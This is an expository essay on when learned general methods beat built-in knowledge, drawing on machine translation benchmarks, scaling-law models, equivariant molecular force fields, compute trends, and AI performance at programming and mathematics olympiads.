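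In neural machine translation, people choose the network's design and supply translated sentences, but they don't supply a dictionary, a phrase table or a grammar. (Whether the sentences count as human knowledge is a separate question.) Even the division of words into pieces comes from statistics. Byte-pair encoding starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until it has a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 pieces. These needn't match the parts a linguist would identify.

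Koehn and Knowles found that splitting unfamiliar words into pieces works fairly well. For German words that never appeared in training, a neural system was right 60.1% of the time and a phrase-based one 53.2%. The neural system split "choreographiertes" into three pieces and correctly produced "choreographed", but it translated "einkesselte", which means "closed in on", as "stabbed". The phrase-based system left both words in German, which doesn't help the reader understand them but does show that a translation is missing.

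Google began to replace its phrase-based system with a neural network in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Its researchers had asked bilingual people to rate translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the average rating rose from 3.69 with the old system to 4.26 with the network, compared with 4.64 for human translators, so the network closed about 60% of the gap. For English to Spanish, the average rose from 4.89 to 5.43, compared with 5.50 for human translators, which closed nearly 90% of the gap. The test used single sentences without context, which makes the task easier for a machine. Training one model on a standard French dataset took about six days on 96 graphics processors.

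### How much text a network needs

Google had enormous collections of translated text, but most languages have no such collections. Koehn and Knowles therefore trained both types of system on increasingly large portions of an English–Spanish collection. They measured quality with *BLEU*, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its word sequences with those in a human translation.

Two years later, *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019) repeated the comparison on German–English TED talks. Sennrich and Zhang suspected that the earlier network had done badly on small collections because its settings were designed for large ones. The table combines the results, but scores for different language pairs are not comparable.

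| Languages | Words of English in training | Phrase-based | Neural, standard settings | Neural, tuned for little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 | – |
| English–Spanish | 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 | – |
| English–Spanish | 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 | – |
| German–English | 0.1 million | 15.9 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| German–English | 3.2 million | 26.6 | 25.7 | 32.8 |

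In the first experiment, the network overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training text. With all the data, it also beat the score of 30.4 achieved by a phrase-based system with an additional language model trained on two billion words. With the least data, the network translated very badly. Given "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", it wrote a fluent Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. With 16 times as much text it wrote about a Syrian strategy, and with 32 times as much it translated the phrase correctly.

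Tuning moved the crossover point to somewhere below 100,000 words, since the tuned network won at every size that Sennrich and Zhang tried. That is at least 150 times less text. (They describe the original crossover as more than 100 million words, but Koehn and Knowles put it at 15 million.) The improvement at 100,000 words came in stages:

- Methods that had become standard since the first experiment, including a better network design, raised the score from 0 to 7.2.
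- Cutting the vocabulary from 14,000 pieces to 2,000 raised it to 12.1, because the network saw each piece more often.
- Smaller training batches, and hiding many random words during training so that the network couldn't memorize sentences, raised it to 15.9.
- Adjusting the remaining settings, such as the number of layers, raised it to 16.6.

None of these changes required knowledge of German, and the same settings worked for Korean–English, where the tuned network scored 10.4 and the phrase-based system 6.6. Sennrich and Zhang also tested a component that gives each source word a more direct route to its translation, which builds in the assumption that translation works partly word by word. It added 0.6 points to a half-tuned network but slightly lowered the score of the fully tuned one. A designed component, or even a whole phrase-based system, can look valuable only because the general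 method isn't working properly yet.

A score of 16.6 still means poor translations, and the subject of the training text matters as well as the amount. Koehn and Knowles also trained systems on one subject and tested them on others. When trained on text from every subject, both kinds of system translated our German sentence correctly. Trained only on legal texts, the phrase-based system wrote "In order to implement dich Schaue", presumably because "um" usually means "in order to" in laws. A network trained on software manuals wrote "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls." The last is unrelated to the source, but it is such good English that a reader who knows no German has no reason to doubt it.

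Translation programs, like speech recognizers, use beam search, which follows several partial sentences at once. Following a few helped, but following many made neural translations worse, mainly because the program found very short translations that the network wrongly rated as highly probable. More search finds outputs with higher scores, so it can make results worse when the score is flawed.

### General language models at WMT

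The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began in 2017 as a translation network. A general language model needs no training specifically for translation. A user can ask it to translate "Schaue um dich herum" into English, and it draws on everything it has learned from text in both languages, most of which isn't translated. In 2024 one of these models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won nine language pairs at WMT, one more than the best system that a participant submitted (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024).

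The 2025 comparison used harder texts and professional annotators, who marked errors and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or shared first place among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. These are some of the results for translation from English:

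| Into | Human translators | Best general model | Best submitted translation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 80.2 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 86.9 (Claude 4) | 88.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91.1 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 51.9 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 68.3 |

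General models mostly won, but nearly all the submitted systems were built on language models, so the contest was no longer between learning and linguistics. Algharb, the winner for Chinese, started from a general model with 14 billion parameters. Its developers trained it further on translation, and it generates several candidate translations and chooses among them. This makes it a specialized system, which is different from one with built-in knowledge, and its win shows that specialization can still beat much larger models.

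People remained ahead in Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese. Some of the human translations may have been careless, as in Russian, where nine systems scored higher than the professionals. The scores for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, are close to meaningless. The best system got 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, and the annotators barely agreed with each other.

The same evaluation shows that automatic scores can mislead. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small translation model based on Tencent's Hunyuan, ranked first by automatic measures in every language pair but one, but human annotators usually ranked it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect the gap arose because its training rewarded high scores on similar measures. In Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first by automatic measures, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, probably because it wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. For 2026,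 the organizers announced that people would rate every system, instead of using automatic measures to leave some out (Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*).

Tencent compared its newest translation model, Hy-MT3, with general models and commercial services on 20 of the language pairs from the 2026 test. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that, with two language models as judges, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 89.5 points, Hy-MT3 85.6 and Microsoft Translator 66.5. With a different judge, the first two scored almost the same, 81.7 and 81.1, and Microsoft Translator was again far behind, at 67.0. The two models' large lead over Microsoft Translator is therefore much more convincing than GPT-6.1-Sol's small lead over Hy-MT3.

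GPT-6.1-Sol also reasoned before it answered, and Hy-MT3 didn't. Among models that answered directly, the best general one scored 86.9, barely ahead of Hy-MT3, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each piece of text. Specialization currently gives similar quality with much less computation. Using more computation during translation, including for search, can also improve results. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write a series of candidate translations for all 23 directions of the 2026 contest. A learned judge, rather than the probability that misled earlier networks, then compared the candidates in pairs, and the overall winner became the final translation. On the previous year's test, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

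### Languages with little text

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little translated text, so built-in knowledge should help them most. But trained systems keep improving on languages with less text. The previous version of Hy-MT3 covered 38 languages and scored 63.9 on translation between Chinese and 64 languages with less text. Tencent raised the score to 91.5 by extending the training to 102 languages, without a grammar for each one.

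Kalamang is a much harder case because fewer than 200 people speak it, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, and almost none of it appears on the internet. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) reports that even leading models score close to zero on it without help. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 for translation into English on chrF, a measure like BLEU that compares sequences of letters. Tanzer, who had learned the language from the same material, scored 51.6.

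Seth Aycock and colleagues later separated the grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit to translation came from the examples. This weakened what had looked like strong evidence that a general model can use a linguist's explanations. A small translation network trained on the examples did about as well as a large model given the whole book. The explanations were more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) cites two studies in which reference grammars improved translation. But Aycock's comparison is more informative, because a grammar book contains both rules and translated sentences, and a test of the whole book can't show which of them helped.

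Dictionaries are easier to use. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) gives the model the closest dictionary entry for words in a Kalamang sentence, along with translated sentences that contain similar words. But many words have several meanings, and a dictionary entry doesn't indicate which one applies, the same problem rule-writers faced with "um". *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* brings back a grammatical parser to supply some of the missing information.

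Other researchers divide translation into stages, as the old rule-based systems did. *MAS-Bai* (2026) translates Bai, a language of southwestern China, into Chinese from a script based on Chinese characters. Its developers had 6,536 translated sentences. They built a *scaffold*, a set of hand-written prompts, tools and control steps around a trained model. Separate agents interpret ambiguous characters, analyze word order, find similar sentences and write the Chinese. People chose these stages, as they chose analysis, transfer and generation for the rule-based systems, but a language model does the work within each one.

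Purely hand-written systems are also still being built. The 2026 WMT contest included Northern Sámi, which has about 25,000 speakers in the far north of Europe. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a Northern Sámi entry by Flammie Pirinen that uses Apertium, an open-source rule-based system. Pirinen built the Sámi–English translator by combining existing dictionaries and adapting existing rules, which requires no collection of Sámi–English sentences.

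## Why learned methods overtake built-in knowledge, and when they should not

In vision and translation, researchers measured how much data a general method needed before it beat a system with more built-in structure. A simple model of error explains why such crossover points exist, and why some comparisons may never have one. It treats a system's error as a floor plus a term that shrinks as training data grows:

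error = floor + constant / n^exponent

Here n is the amount of training data, though it can also be the amount of computation. The *scaling exponent* determines how quickly the second term shrinks. Halving that term takes four times as much data with an exponent of 1/2, and eight times as much with an exponent of 1/3.

### Two invented systems

Suppose that with n thousand examples, a hand-built system has an error of 10 + 20/n^(1/2) percent and a general one has an error of 2 + 60/n^(1/3) percent.

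| Training examples | Hand-built system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| 10,000 | 16.3% | 29.8% |
| 100,000 | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| 1 million | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 million | 10.2% | 4.8% |

The curves cross near 280,000 examples. The hand-built system has the better exponent, so it learns faster, but its error can never fall below 10%. A team with 100,000 examples would be right to prefer the hand-built system. If better engineering lowered its error floor from 10% to 5%, the general system would need about 6.3 million examples to catch up, more than 20 times as many.

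If both floors are zero and both exponents are 1/3, with constants of 30 for the hand-built system and 60 for the general one, the hand-built system has half the error at every dataset size. The general system needs eight times as much data to match it, and never overtakes it with the same amount of data. The gap may still stop mattering in practice, since at a billion examples the errors are 0.3% and 0.6%.

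Sutton's argument therefore requires both more data and built-in knowledge that comes with a higher floor or a worse exponent. A worse exponent is sufficient by itself. For example, with both floors at zero and n in thousands of examples, 20/n^(1/3) and 60/n^(1/2) cross at 729,000 examples. When Sutton says that the gains from built-in knowledge level off, he is in effect claiming that it raises the floor.

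### Where error floors come from

Part of a system's error floor comes from the task. If some test labels are wrong, for example, even a perfect system will seem to make mistakes. This part is the same for every system, so it can't cause two systems' error curves to cross.

The rest comes from the system's own assumptions. Convolution works because neighboring pixels tend to be related, but Walton (2025) points out in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that a pixel in a QR code does little to predict the one across a sharp edge. A stricter assumption can make some errors impossible to remove. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes a network for simulating molecules in which each atom receives information only from its nearest neighbors. That network can't learn interactions it can't represent, however much training data it gets.

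Learned systems of fixed size also have error floors. In speech recognition, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million after about 860. Researchers can lower this floor by making the network larger, which takes only more computation. But a larger classifier on top of SIFT, the hand-designed image feature, would still lack the information SIFT discards.

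### The exponents of ordinary networks

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of processor time to measure exponents in four fields. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of a dataset and looked for the best network size for each portion.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, one guess | 0.31 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10 times |
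| German–English translation | 0.13 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The last figure is only an illustration, because it assumes a floor of zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so real networks learn from additional data much more slowly than expected.

Within each field, changing the network's design hardly affected the exponent. Two speech recognizers with different structures both had exponents of about 0.30, and two kinds of word-prediction network also had matching exponents. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, as in the second invented example, where an advantage lasts forever.

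Such an advantage can match the effect of a lot of extra data when the curve is shallow. A design that cuts error by 10% is equivalent to having 1.4 times as much data in speech recognition, 2.3 times in translation and 5 times in word prediction. But the comparison included only neural networks that learned their own features, so it can't show whether built-in knowledge changes the exponent.

### Knowledge that is exactly true

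Symmetries offer a cleaner test because some of them hold exactly, so building those in does not raise the error floor. If you rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is *equivariant* if its design guarantees that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way.

Building the eight symmetries of a Go board into a program can at best cut the data it needs to an eighth. This reduction is a constant factor, so it does not change the exponent in the scaling law that relates performance to data.

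Rotations in space are harder to count because there are infinitely many of them. A theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan links the exponent to the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Halving the distance between neighboring examples takes four times as many examples in two dimensions, eight times as many in three, and 2^d times as many in d, so the exponent should be proportional to 1/d. Describing the positions of 20 atoms takes 60 numbers. Three numbers specify a rotation, so ignoring orientation leaves 57. On this theory, the exponent should improve by only about 5%.

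*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of knowledge with simulated solid objects that fall and collide. It compared a standard transformer with one whose internal calculations respect rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at a third. The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data.

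The equivariant network had about half the error of the standard one at every compute budget tested. The scaling exponents for computation were 0.268 for the standard network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping margins of error. The equivariant network will keep its lead at any budget if the true exponents are equal. If the central estimates are exactly right, the standard network will overtake it at about 10²⁷ operations, but that is 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment, which is too far to extrapolate reliably.

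At the measured slope, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error and match the equivariant network. That figure is based on arithmetic operations, not training time. Brehmer and colleagues note that training time could differ as much as tenfold between two networks with the same number of operations, and that their equivariant network used the processors less efficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear on the hardware they had.

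With a fixed amount of computation and much less data, the equivariant network's lead grew. The standard network caught up when it trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples, but only after thousands of passes through the data. People still supplied the knowledge, but through the training data instead of the architecture, as with the altered photographs used to train DeiT.

### Molecular force fields

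The most detailed recent evidence comes from chemistry. Given the positions of a set of atoms, a *force field* estimates their energy and the force on each one, which lets a program simulate how the atoms move. Standard quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies and forces, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so chemists train neural networks to imitate them.

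Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four networks on up to 34 million molecular structures.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Error removed by tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Has to learn it | 0.31 | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, with simple arrows for direction | 0.39 | 0.17 | 33% |
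| GemNet-OC | Built in, through distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, with finer descriptions of direction | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |

The networks with more built-in geometry have better exponents, so their lead grows with scale, which reverses the usual pattern. On the fitted curves, eSEN starts behind GemNet-OC and passes it at about 10¹⁶ operations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same order when they measured training time instead of operations, so slow hardware doesn't cancel the effect.

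Symmetry alone probably isn't the cause. The data exponent more than doubles between the first row and the last, but removing three of 60 dimensions should have changed it by only about 5%. The networks also differ in other ways; GemNet-OC, for example, models interactions among four atoms at a time. In a separate test, eSEN's compute exponent improved when it was given finer descriptions of direction, although its symmetry didn't change. The geometric networks may do better mainly because they can compute useful things that the unconstrained one can't easily express.

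Trying to teach the symmetry during training didn't bring the same benefit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalized the unconstrained network for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. This took six times as much computation per example and left the compute exponent unchanged. They tested only one such penalty. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) applies a different one to a transformer's internal representation of the molecule.

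A larger gap in the study is that it left out plain transformers, which were unstable in training, so its "unconstrained" network may be a weak representative of general methods. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) did get a plain transformer to work in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. It first learned to predict which range an energy or force falls into, and then the exact value. Its input listed the atoms and their coordinates, but not which atoms were close together.

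The transformer learned some physics anyway. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. Most of the drop came within 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), about where designers of geometric networks usually set their cutoffs. With a billion parameters, the transformer was competitive with eSEN given the same training computation. It would have been far behind if the slopes Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured applied to every network without built-in symmetry.

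Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, tested built-in geometry within a single design. Their network, AllScAIP, has two optional components that supply the angles and distances between atoms in a convenient form. These are the errors of the version with 85 million parameters, in thousandths of an electronvolt (per atom for energy, and per ångström for force):

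| | 4 million examples | 102 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error with built-in geometry | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Energy error without it | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| Force error with built-in geometry | 6.88 | 5.10 |
| Force error without it | 7.55 | 5.23 |

With 4 million examples, the built-in geometry improved predictions of both energy and forces. With 102 million, it made energy predictions slightly worse and force predictions slightly better, though differences this small could be partly luck. The network ran 3.6 times faster without the two components, which is a much clearer difference. A smaller version with 35 million parameters still benefited from them on the larger dataset, so a network apparently needs enough capacity as well as enough data to learn the geometry itself.

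The component that remained valuable was attention between all pairs of atoms, which is a general method. Removing it from the plainer network raised the energy error on the large dataset from 0.64 to 0.96. But AllScAIP still has some physics built in. Qu and colleagues kept the rule that forces must follow from the energy, because they expected a network to have trouble learning conservation of energy precisely. They also designed the model so that moving a whole molecule, or listing its atoms in a different order, doesn't change the predicted energy.

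Earlier research on images also gives some support for learning symmetry. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that a network's size, amount of training data or training method could matter more than its architecture in how well it respected symmetries. Networks designed to be equivariant sometimes broke the symmetry in their intermediate steps.

Exponents may also be less stable than these comparisons suggest. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three force fields on between 10,000 and 1.16 million structures and fitted a floor and an exponent to each set of results. They selected the training structures in ten ways. For the same network, the exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on the selection method. This variation is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst networks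 in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. The ranking of the selection methods also changed with the test set, and no method consistently beat random selection.

Floors were even harder to estimate. When a network did badly on small datasets, the fitted floor could fall almost to zero for no good reason. This is a serious practical problem for the crossover model, because the floor decides the outcome in the first invented example and is hardly visible until the curve has flattened.

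Together, the force-field studies show that building in correct knowledge about geometry helps most when data or network size is limited. With 100 million examples, a well-designed general network can learn most of that knowledge. The studies don't support a general rule about whether built-in symmetry improves or worsens the exponent.

### Computing power in five fields

Thompson and colleagues measured how much computing power has contributed to progress in chess, Go and three fields with more economic value.

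| Field | Gain from tenfold computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | About 50% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 70% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |

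Forecasts further ahead depended less closely on computing power, with 73% for seven days. The protein figures are weak because they come from only five programs. Computing power and programming skill both rise over time, so some of the gains correlated with hardware could be due to better programming. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have tested the effect directly, for example by letting a weather program run twice as long. They also count the algorithm changes needed to use the additional power.

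These results often support computation more than general methods. Weather programs solve equations from physics, and oil companies simulate how sound waves travel through rock. Both rely on built-in knowledge, and both improved substantially with more computing power. The three-day forecast error in the United States fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, partly because forecasters could divide the atmosphere into smaller blocks. Halving a block's length, width and height takes eight times the computation. Most of the chess programs in the data also used evaluations written by hand.

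In chess, computing power growing 38% a year added about 34 Elo a year on its own. If programmers spend a year adding chess knowledge worth 100 Elo, a rival team that only buys faster hardware will match that gain in about three years.

But the first team can buy the same hardware. Falling prices make old results obsolete, but if the team's knowledge is still worth 100 Elo on the new machines, its program remains 100 Elo ahead, as in the invented example with equal exponents.

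Hand-tuning loses for other reasons. The work may take longer than the three years it saves, or the knowledge may matter less once a program can search deeper. It can also slow the program down. By the same chess figures, halving a program's speed lowers its rating by about 73 Elo, so a new evaluation feature that halves the speed is worth adding only if it would add more than 73 Elo at equal speed. This is one way built-in knowledge can inhibit progress, as Sutton claims, even if the knowledge is correct.

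### Hardware and fading returns

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere, has made two objections to treating such results as a law. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but they became practical on a large scale only after companies developed graphics processors for video games.

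The force-field studies provide some evidence for this. Equivariant networks use many small operations that graphics processors handle badly, whereas AllScAIP relies on attention, for which engineers have written extremely fast code because language models need it. The 3.6-fold speedup from removing AllScAIP's geometric components therefore partly reflects what current chips and software do well. If the industry had spent as much effort on geometric operations, the comparison might look different. Still, a team choosing a design today has to use existing hardware, and that hardware doesn't always decide which design is better. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the geometric networks kept their advantage in real training time.

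Hooker also objects, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), that the returns to larger training runs are fading. She points out that small recent models often beat much larger older ones, which makes training computation a poor guide to performance. If a general method levels off early, it may never reach the crossover point. In the first invented example, a general system with a floor of 12% instead of 2% would always do worse.

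The supply of computation is still growing quickly, though more slowly than before. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. However, Hooker questions what the additional computation achieves, so growth in supply doesn't answer her.

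Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Chips don't get cheaper nearly that fast, so most of the saving must come from better training methods and more efficient models. Hooker is therefore right that raw computation explains only part of recent progress. But this doesn't much help the case for hand-built systems, because a better way to train a network is an improvement to a general method.

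Diminishing returns are also normal on these curves and don't mean that progress has stopped. In chess, each additional 242 Elo has taken ten times as much computing power as the last. Steady progress depended on exponential growth in computing power, which was affordable because prices fell. Thompson and colleagues warn that if prices stop falling, the cost of each step will rise exponentially.

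Faster chips don't make everything a learning system needs easier to get. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) draw attention to how long a system must wait to find out whether its output was good. They argue that built-in biases help in writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. The wait is a bigger problem in laboratory work. If an experiment takes a week and a laboratory can run only one at a time, a system that learns from the results gets about 50 examples a year, however much computation it has. At that rate, the general system in the first invented example would need more than 5,000 years to reach the crossover point.

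## Programming contests, mathematics and protein structure since 2024

A computer can test a contest program in seconds and check a formal proof without human help, so researchers can train a model on huge numbers of its own attempts at programming and mathematics. Checking a predicted protein structure requires slower laboratory work, but models can learn from the structures biologists have measured over decades. In all three fields, researchers have recently tried a more general system on a task that a hand-tailored one had already done.

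### The informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for high school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each. A program earns part of a problem's points if it solves only an easier version, called a subtask. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two of the company's systems on the 2024 problems. Both are language models that learned by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. The earlier one, o1-ioi, was the general model o1 with extra training on programming. It competed during the olympiad itself, and people designed the procedure that chose its submissions:

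1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The procedure kept 256 inputs per subtask that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. It ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs always matched. Programs that agree throughout are probably all right or all wrong, so one submission can test the whole group.
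4. It ranked the groups by a learned score, with penalties for errors and for failing the published examples. The designers tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The successor, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and used none of this procedure. It received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

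| System | How it chose submissions | Limit per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | The 50 with the most computation | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The hand-designed procedure scored 57 points more than choosing at random, a little over a quarter of the gap between choosing at random and submitting everything.

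Without being told to, o3 often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, and compared its answers with those of the fast program on small inputs. Human contestants also do this, and it serves much the same purpose as the test inputs in o1-ioi's procedure.

Most of the benefit of the hand-designed procedure came from its simplest rule, which rejected programs that failed the published examples. On Codeforces, a contest website with an Elo-like rating scale, o1 was rated 1,673, and extra training on programming raised the rating to 1,807. Adding the simplest rule raised it to 2,092, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724.

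The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure, because o3 was also a much better model. OpenAI tested o3 after the olympiad and didn't report a score for it with the old procedure. The results show that a better model can do without the procedure, but not whether the procedure would still add points.

Experiments at Nvidia suggest that some procedures for generating and selecting programs can raise a model's score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the procedure submits ten that differ from each other and gives the model their scores before the next round. Five rounds use all 50 submissions. On the 2025 problems, Nvidia's larger model scored 304 points with a single program per problem, 344 after one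 round of GenCorrect and 502 after five, compared with a gold threshold of 438.

Much of this gain comes from the information in submission scores rather than from knowledge of programming. A model can learn from a score only if something submits the program and passes the score back. GenCorrect also drops the first step of o1-ioi's procedure by giving the model all the subtasks at once and letting it choose which to work on. Ficek and colleagues found that this required far fewer programs.

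Nvidia then tailored the system to the 2026 olympiad, for example by having it write 1,000 programs in the last round and rank them with generated tests. The tailored system scored 535.4 points during the contest, compared with 498.27 for the best student. In five later runs, the standard procedure averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the tailoring added about 14 points at most, and the difference may be due to chance. As part of the tailoring, Nvidia also stored the model's numbers less precisely, which let it write programs 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

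Hand-designed selection has been especially useful to teams without the strongest models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, to gold level at the 2025 olympiad. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI reached gold there with several general models, none trained for the event, and finished behind only five of the 330 students.

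A month later, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the models chose their submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Their first answer was correct on 11 of the problems, so a procedure for choosing among thousands of programs would have had little to improve.

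### From formal proofs to plain text at the mathematical olympiad

Mathematics changed in a similar way over the same two years. Google DeepMind entered two specialized systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof wrote its proofs in *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics. A network proposed steps, a tree search like AlphaZero's explored them, and Lean rejected any that were logically invalid. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-written program. The model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and the program applied the rules of geometry.

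AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI's Alexander Wei attributed the result to general reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering, rather than to a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The seven-point improvement is only a rough measure of progress because the two exams differed. A clearer change is that people no longer had to translate the problems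 by hand.

Specialized provers also improved. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, writes its proofs in Lean and also solved five of the six problems in 2025. The general models had therefore caught up with formal systems but had not clearly beaten them.

By 2026, olympiad scores could no longer distinguish the two approaches. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the Chinese company RedNote announced the first perfect score by an AI model. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI and to a system from the mathematics startup Axiom Math. All four scored 42, the maximum, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026).

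### Research proofs of 2026

Formal checkers became more important when general models began to write proofs in ordinary language, because a research proof can take experts months to read, while an olympiad proof takes a grader minutes.

Lean, a proof-checking program, dates from 2013. Mathematicians rewrite a proof as code, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Like the rules of Go in AlphaZero, Lean identifies a correct result without showing how to find it. But new proofs build on its large library of theorems that people have already formalized.

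These are some of the main results of 2026:

| Result | Who or what found the proof | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers | Claude, Anthropic's general model | Claude and an employee formalized it afterwards |
| The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI's models | Complete formal version at publication |
| Full or partial solutions to 372 open problems | An OpenAI model | Complete formal proofs for 42% |
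| The local smoothing conjecture, about how waves focus | An OpenAI model | Formal version the next day |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | An OpenAI model | Formal version at publication |
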